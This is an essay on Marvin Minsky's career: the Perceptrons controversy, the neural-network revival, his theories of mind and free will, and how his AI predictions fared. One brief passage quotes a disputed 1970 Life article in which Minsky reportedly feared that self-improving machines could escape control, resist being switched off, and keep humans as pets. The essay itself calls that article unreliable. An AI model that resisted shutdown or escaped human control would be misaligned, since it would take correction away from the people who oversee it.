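Minsky told Bernstein that a perceptron can't put together things that are "visually nonlocal", which is a fair summary of these results. He illustrated this by putting a spoon behind a bowl, and added that people can't do this sort of thing either without some extra procedure. The two tangled spirals on the book's cover illustrate a similar point. They look alike until the reader traces the lines and finds that only one is in a single piece.

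The Profile omits an important qualification, that the theorems apply only to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt's associators were fixed, but a network that could also train these detectors might find the useful ones. Minsky and Papert had no theorem against this, only an "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile". A reader of the Profile would reasonably conclude that they had ruled out learning networks in general.

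### Did the book stop the research?

Bernstein writes that Minsky and Papert "set out to kill the Perceptron, or, at least, to establish its limitations", and that Minsky considered this a social service to the field. The quoted words are Bernstein's own, so alone they are weak evidence of motive. But Papert (1988) came close to confirming it in the *Daedalus* essay *One AI or Many?*. He admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the work and that part of the motive was to stop money and effort from going into what he still considered misleading applications.

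Papert also insisted that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons *can* do. He blamed the culture of AI, in which researchers wanted a verdict on each type of machine, for turning a study of particular tasks into proof that networks were bad. However, he made a larger concession than any in the Profile when he admitted that the book misleadingly suggested one-layer machines were central to the subject.

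Papert's essay also corrects Bernstein's claim that Minsky was not among the many people who took up perceptrons. Papert recalled that Minsky, though a critic of perceptrons, had worked on such machines for years, as had Papert himself. He also recalled that they met at a conference where they gave overlapping papers on what the machines could do.

Much of Papert's essay retells the history as *Snow White*, with Minsky and Papert as the huntsmen whom a jealous sister science sends to kill neural networks. Papert was making fun of the version that network researchers told, but The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* reported the tale as his own history of computer science. It also wrongly said he had conceded that networks had supplanted AI.

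In 1981 Minsky had different regrets about *Perceptrons*, the book he wrote with Seymour Papert, which he called "overkill". He told Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". He said he and Papert had spent a year too long on it and solved all the easy problems, which left nothing for students, so ten years passed without another significant paper.

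This is an exaggeration with some truth in it if "the subject" means the mathematics of what perceptrons can compute, but it is wrong if "the subject" means neural networks. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States published network models of memory in 1972. Stephen Grossberg worked on the theory of networks throughout the decade. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima described a multilayer network for recognising patterns in 1975 and a better one, the neocognitron, in 1980. Its layers of local detectors were a forerunner of the networks that later transformed computer vision. Minsky either didn't know about this work or didn't count it as part of the subject.

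The research did shrink, but the book can't be the only reason, because the decline began before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had built networks called Madalines, couldn't find a good way to train more than one layer and moved towards signal processing. By 1966, the Stanford Research Institute group that had built a network machine called Minos had turned to a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. Rosenblatt, the approach's most persuasive advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971.

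Funding is another possible explanation. The Office of Naval Research supported Rosenblatt, while ARPA supported symbolic AI on a much larger scale. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites testimony from Marvin Denicoff, an official at the naval office, about the size of this gap. ARPA's large grants began around 1963, so their timing fits better than the book's.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran made the most thorough study of the episode. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) treats it as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In articles from 1993 and 1996, he argued that the proofs could be interpreted in several ways, and that the rise of symbolic AI as an institution made the most damaging interpretation official. His argument explains well why so many people thought a result about single-layer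 networks had settled the whole question.

But Olazaran's method has a weakness. He holds that one side's technical superiority can't explain how a controversy ends, because the controversy itself decides which side is superior. His method therefore gives little weight to the facts that nobody in the 1960s had a satisfactory way to train networks with several layers, and that research on them revived when researchers had one.

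Yuxi Liu, in *The Perceptron Controversy*, puts more weight on the technical obstacles to building larger networks. Papert denied that better hardware explained the revival, since the influential demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was right about the demonstrations, but useful networks needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1970.

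Most likely, work on networks stalled because of the training problem, ARPA's funding made symbolic AI the obvious choice for researchers, and *Perceptrons* then discouraged them from returning to networks. The book probably prolonged the decline more than it caused it.

### The revival

In April 1982, four months after the Profile appeared, the physicist John Hopfield published a paper on networks in which every unit connects to the others and each connection has the same strength in both directions. If each unit is either +1 or −1, the state of the whole network has an "energy",

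*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the states of two units, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection, and the sum runs over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders. When units change one at a time to agree with the weighted signals they receive, the energy never rises, so the network settles into a stable state. Hopfield chose the weights so that stored memories were stable states. Given part of a memory, the network could often recover the rest. His paper attracted physicists to a subject that most AI researchers had abandoned.

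**Back-propagation** was the answer to the training problem. It uses units that respond smoothly instead of switching at a threshold, so a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It compares the output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Paul Werbos described the idea in his 1974 Harvard thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

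One of their test cases was the "exactly one of two inputs" problem. Papert described a network that solved it after 2,232 presentations, or 558 rounds of the four combinations, and learned a useful detector that nobody had given it. He thought its slowness was at least as significant as its success. He warned that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", because the examples were tiny and networks "scale very badly".

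This was a reasonable worry in 1988, but it turned out to be wrong. Larger networks generally worked better with more data and faster computers. The leading AI systems today, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks with many layers. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made this kind of machine learning possible. The theorems in *Perceptrons* are still true of the machines they describe.

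Minsky's later, more favorable view of the perceptron has also held up. He told Bernstein that it was so simple, and did so much for its size, that it would be astonishing if nature didn't use it somewhere, perhaps inside individual neurons. David Marr and James Albus had already proposed something similar around 1970 for the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, and their theory remains influential. Minsky may even have underestimated neurons. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that branches of human cortical neurons respond in a way that would let one cell solve the "exactly one" problem.

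Minsky's judgment that Rosenblatt had led people down "a false path" has held up less well. He told Bernstein that students still wrote to ask why he tried to program intelligence instead of building a nervous system that would create it spontaneously. He gave this as an example of the naive idea he had outgrown. The students were closer than he was to what eventually worked, although it did not happen spontaneously and required back-propagation, enormous amounts of data and a great deal of engineering.

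## What did Minsky say about machine minds, and what became of his hopes?

Minsky gave up on his learning machine but not on machine intelligence. His reasons for thinking a machine could have a mind are scattered through the Profile in anecdotes and asides. He made the case more carefully in two essays, from 1965 and 1982.

### Originality from ignorance

At Dartmouth, Minsky followed a procedure by hand and found a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image. He told Bernstein that he nearly jumped out of his chair, because he had never heard of this proof and had expected a long search for one that used two separate triangles. A person would hesitate to count one triangle as two, he said, just as nobody claims to own two houses because their house has a front door and a back door. The procedure used only the relations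 between the parts of triangles, so nothing kept it from counting one triangle as two. Its "originality had emerged from its ignorance". In 1959 a program by Herbert Gelernter, a physicist at IBM, found the same proof on a real computer.

Minsky was wrong about Euclid's proof, which he used for comparison. He said Euclid dropped a perpendicular from the top of the triangle to the base, but that is the schoolbook version. Euclid extended the two equal sides below the base and compared triangles formed by the extensions. He couldn't have used the perpendicular at that point, because his method of drawing one depends on the theorem he was proving about base angles.

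The story shows that a procedure can surprise its author. It's weaker evidence of originality, because Minsky had chosen the heuristic of looking for congruent triangles, which happened to suit the problem. He next tried to prove that a triangle with two equal angle bisectors has two equal sides. Neither the procedure nor Minsky found a proof. A physicist at Harvard later showed him one remembered from high school in China.

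A year after the Profile, Minsky argued in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that creativity is nothing special. People call work creative, he said, when they don't understand how someone did it. He thought that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of a genius. The difference might begin by accident, for example when a child filling a bucket with sand becomes interested in how one gets better at it. Each improvement in learning would then make the next one easier. He gave no evidence that geniuses develop this way, though the idea is attractive.

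### Does anyone really know what a line is?

Thomas Evans's analogy program stored a line as something defined by two points. Minsky admitted to Bernstein that the machine didn't "really" know what a line was, but he believed that nothing in people really knows either, except that the visual system identifies certain inputs with "lineness". He thought the connections among those inputs were what mattered.

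The 1982 essay develops this idea using the number three. A child can recognise three things by counting them, by matching them one to one with a standard set, or by seeing them as a group of two and one. Minsky thought it foolish to ask which of these is the real meaning. Each method supports the others, and the child can switch when one fails. Mathematicians prefer a single chain of definitions because they "want to get stuck". The whole chain collapses at the first contradiction, so they find out at once. Minsky thought this approach was good for mathematics but bad as psychology.

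This is a good reply to anyone who thinks understanding is a single ingredient that people have and machines lack, but it doesn't help the case for Evans's program much. By Minsky's own standard, something with only one meaning hardly means anything, and the program had only a few ways of dealing with lines. It also had no visual system to connect the idea of a line to things in the world, which was the exception Minsky made for people. He conceded in the essay that most computer systems of the time could fairly be accused of not understanding words.

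The harder objection is Searle's argument that adding more connections only produces a better simulation. Minsky replied by asking whether several hundred thousand tricks might capture meaning if several hundred don't. Searle would have said no, for the same reason. Minsky's position is more useful to an engineer because it suggests what to build next, but he didn't show that a large enough collection of tricks would amount to understanding. He mostly refused to treat "understand" as a word that science had to define.

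### Free will and the inner self

Early in the Profile, Bernstein quotes Minsky on free will from a paper published in 1965. Minsky, in *Matter, Mind and Models*, used a simple definition: one thing is a model of another, for a particular observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions about the other. He then explained the belief in free will in roughly these steps:

1. People answer questions about the world by consulting a model of it in their heads. This includes a model of themselves, which they use for questions such as how tall they are.
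2. To say what kind of thing they are, they need a further, simplified model of that self-model.
3. In this simplified model, some of their behaviour follows rules they recognise, and some doesn't.
4. They could put the rest down to chance. But people learn in childhood to resent compulsion, and being controlled by chance seems as humiliating as being controlled by rules.
5. They therefore add a third part, the will. They can't say anything definite about it, because whenever they discover a regularity in it, they move that regularity to the part that follows rules.

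The last step explains rather well why people find free will so hard to describe. However, explaining why people believe something doesn't show that the belief is false. Many philosophers also think that people who completely obey natural laws can still have free will, provided they act for their own reasons, and Minsky's argument doesn't address that view.

Minsky concluded that intelligent machines would be as confused and stubborn about consciousness and free will as people are. Chatbots can now produce confused statements on both subjects that sound very human. This doesn't confirm his theory, because chatbots learned from enormous amounts of human writing on those subjects.

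By 1982 Minsky had extended the argument to the self. If a little person inside the head does the understanding, that person needs another inside to do the same, and so on. He concluded that the single inner self is an illusion, though one that morality and planning probably need, and proposed the society of mind as an alternative.

### A mind as an administration

Minsky told Bernstein that he wanted an "administrative theory" of intelligence rather than one general theory. It would explain how a mind can have enough parts, and how those parts can know enough about each other, to solve the problems it meets. Some parts know about the world, while others know about those parts, including which of them is good at learning a particular kind of thing.

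He and Papert had developed the idea while trying to make a computer see and handle blocks. They found that a program with one central plan was too rigid, so they wrote programs whose parts could interrupt and call on one another. The 1982 essay gives an example from Winograd's SHRDLU. One part of the program might guess that "pick" is a verb in "pick up the block", while another checks whether a block is something a person can pick up.

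Minsky added that much of this work must be negative. He borrowed the word "censor" from Freud for a process that recognises the beginning of an old mistake and stops it before it becomes a conscious idea. Thousands of censors might be working at once. People notice only the thought that survives, which would explain why they find common sense so hard to describe.

In the Profile, Minsky described his hope, which he called a fantasy, to eventually "close the circle" so that the whole system could work out how to improve itself. A year later he wrote more boldly that within a generation researchers should be experimenting with programs that write better programs to replace themselves. This took closer to two generations, and AI systems now write much of the code that companies use to develop new AI systems, although people still direct the work.

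The society of mind was never a precise enough theory to test. Minsky published a book about it in 1986, and in a 2007 remark quoted in Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*, he still described the brain similarly, as a series of levels. An event on one level might combine 20 or 50 events on the level below, so knowing everything about neurons wouldn't be enough to explain the highest level. This description is plausible but leaves the levels unspecified. Some large neural networks now contain many smaller "expert" networks and learn which ones to use for each piece of input. The resemblance to Minsky's society is loose, since engineers mainly use this design to save computing power, and the experts rarely have specialities that a person would recognise.

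### Gödel's theorem and thin ice

A mind with so many parts will hold contradictory beliefs. Minsky thought this was a good thing, and he used it to answer a famous argument against thinking machines. The philosopher John Lucas had made that argument in 1961, but the Profile gives only Minsky's answer.

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules that a computer can apply and that can express basic arithmetic has a sentence *G* that means, in effect, "this system cannot prove *G*". The system can't prove *G*, so *G* is true. Lucas argued that if a person's mind were such a system, it couldn't prove its own *G*. But the person can see that *G* is true, he said, so the mind isn't a machine.

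Minsky replied that Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. Neither people nor machines have to be consistent, and he doubted that even Gödel would have claimed to be. He compared a working mathematician to a skater in a community that marks thin ice with red flags. Mathematicians can work without a guarantee of consistency if they are careful around known trouble spots, such as sentences that refer to themselves.

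The flags matter more than Bernstein's readers might realise, because in ordinary logic a single contradiction proves everything. Suppose *A* and not-*A* both hold. From *A* it follows that "*A* or the moon is cheese", and since not-*A* also holds, the moon is cheese. An inconsistent machine therefore needs some way to avoid drawing such conclusions, and Minsky's censors might provide one.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a simpler reply in 1960. A person can see that *G* is true only if they know that the system is consistent. The system itself can prove that *if* it is consistent, then *G* is true. So the person has no advantage without some way of knowing that a system as complicated as a human mind never contradicts itself. This reply doesn't require machines to be inconsistent. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar checked a proof of Gödel's theorem with a theorem-proving program that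 used ordinary logic.

### Children and their mistakes

Minsky liked to ask small children to walk halfway to a wall, then half of the remaining distance, and then to imagine continuing this way. Those who saw the problem laughed. He thought that paradoxes threaten the intellect the way rude jokes threaten the emotions, and that laughing lets people get by with inconsistent logic.

He and Papert also wanted children to use computers to study their own mistakes. Minsky said that to understand a clock, a person has to know what would happen if a gear lost a tooth. Schools teach children to avoid errors, but a child whose program draws the wrong shape can ask what procedure would produce that result. The child could then learn to treat a mistake as a fault in a process, with a particular cause, instead of a judgment on themselves.

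Researchers tested this with LOGO, Papert's programming language for children. In 1984 Roy Pea and Midian Kurland reported that children who had spent a year with LOGO were no better at planning than other children. David Klahr and Sharon Carver had better results in 1988, when they taught children explicitly how to find bugs. Those children also became better at correcting written instructions that had nothing to do with computers. Minsky was probably right that debugging is a useful skill outside programming, but children need someone to teach it to them.

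Minsky also suggested that children's genes delay some mental abilities until the children have mastered simpler ones, because a baby with a full-sized memory might fill it with nonsense. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman similarly found that a neural network learned the grammar of complicated sentences only if it started with a short memory. Six years later Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks without this restriction and often got better results, so the evidence from machines is mixed at best.

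### What Minsky had promised before

The Profile gives no date for a machine as intelligent as a person, which was a change for Minsky. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Both statements are well documented. The second was wrong, since a generation from 1967 ended by the 1990s at the latest.

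The most notorious prediction is less certain. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a November 1970 article for Life magazine, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years" and would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Other researchers told Darrach that this was perhaps wishful, and several suggested 15 years.

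Minsky denied having said it. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, he wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, and he later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot that the article describes, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach had never seen the robot demonstration he described. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspells the name of the robot, Shakey. However, Minsky had been publicly optimistic throughout the 1960s, and Muehlhauser couldn't find a copy of the rebuttal. The quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Minsky believed, and the 1967 statement is enough to show the early optimism.

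Others shared Minsky's optimism, but many people disagreed. In 1961 he bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read print faster than a person with the right program. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The last group was right, since no such machine existed by 2022.

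By the time of the Profile, Minsky was much more cautious. Muehlhauser found a 1981 article in which Minsky repeated McCarthy's estimate that a truly intelligent machine could take "four to 400 years". In 1982 Minsky wrote only that such a machine would take a long time, because researchers knew too little about common sense.

Minsky seems to have been cautious in private too, at least about language. In a Web of Stories interview, he recalled telling Kubrick that computers would speak clearly by 2001 but probably wouldn't understand much of what they said. This was a good prediction, if he remembered the conversation correctly.

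Bernstein asks whether people will feel alienated from machines, but not whether the machines might be dangerous. In Life, Darrach had quoted Minsky as worrying that self-improving machines "could get out of control", that people couldn't simply switch off a computer that ran the economy or national defence, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". These quotations come from the same unreliable article. American Heritage (2001) attributes a different remark about pets to Minsky in 1967, without a source, and it may be a garbled version of this one.

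### How the Profile's expectations turned out

In the Profile, Minsky expected programs to write other programs from informal descriptions. He also thought that robots needed only a relatively small improvement to make automatic factories in space feasible. Bernstein, not Minsky, made the prediction about game champions. Neither man predicted when machines would recognise ordinary speech.

| Expectation or problem | Source | Outcome by late 2026 | Main method |
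|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers champion | Bernstein, "probably quite soon" | Chinook won the world title in 1994 | Search and hand-written rules |
| Chess champion | Bernstein, "probably quite soon" | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Search and hand-written rules |
| Go champion | Bernstein, "probably quite soon" | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Neural networks combined with search |
| Recognising ordinary speech | Minsky, as an unsolved problem | Routine on phones | Learning from recordings |
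| Programs written from informal descriptions | Minsky, "someday" | Routine, including some jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day | Neural networks trained on text and code |
| Automatic factories in space | Minsky, after modest improvements in robots | None, though small uncrewed capsules have made drug crystals in orbit | Conventional automation |

Bernstein was right about all three games, but "quite soon" turned out to mean 13 to 35 years. Checkers and chess came first because programs could search many moves ahead and evaluate the resulting positions with rules people had written. This didn't work for Go, which has far more possible moves, and nobody could write good enough rules for judging a position. AlphaGo had to learn to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself.

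Bernstein was more sceptical that machines could be brilliant. He doubted that Belle, the best chess program of 1981, would have found the queen sacrifice that the 13-year-old Bobby Fischer played against Donald Byrne in 1956. He may have been right about Belle, but a chess program on an ordinary phone now finds the move almost immediately. Bernstein also made the sacrifice sound more mysterious than it was by assuming that Fischer had foreseen the checkmate 24 moves later. Fischer only needed to see that he would quickly get enough material back. Eight moves later he had a rook, two bishops and a pawn for his queen.

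Minsky was right about programming, but not about how it would happen. Researchers spent decades on symbolic systems that derived programs from examples or exact specifications, but these worked mostly for small tasks. The systems that can turn an ordinary description into a long program learned to do this from vast amounts of existing text and code.

Symbolic methods are still in use. Descendants of MACSYMA do algebra for scientists, and some of the best results combine symbolic methods with neural networks. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A symbolic program made the deductions, and when it got stuck, a neural network suggested an extra point or line to draw.

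### Minsky's own verdict

The science writer John Horgan spent a day with Minsky at the MIT laboratory in May 1993. In *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, he wrote that AI had not fulfilled its early promise. Minsky blamed researchers' "physics envy", a wish to reduce the mind to simple formulas, and their work on ever smaller specialities. He said they ignored his view that the mind has many ways of dealing with even a simple problem. Someone with a broken television, for example, might first check the plug, then look for a repairman, which turns the problem into a social one. Minsky no longer considered the laboratory he had founded "a serious research institution".

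Minsky had a point about the narrow specialities, but the remedy turned out to be closer to physics envy than to his society of mind. The most capable AI systems came from applying a few general learning methods to more and more data. Minsky also told Horgan that a machine built on the right theory should start as a baby and "grow up by seeing movies and playing with things". Today's systems learn from pictures and video as well as text, but they need far more examples than any child does.

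Minsky still expected machines to overtake people. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, a revised account of the same visit, Horgan (2026) recalls Minsky predicting that people would soon create machines that could surpass them as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky called him a racist, apparently without irony.
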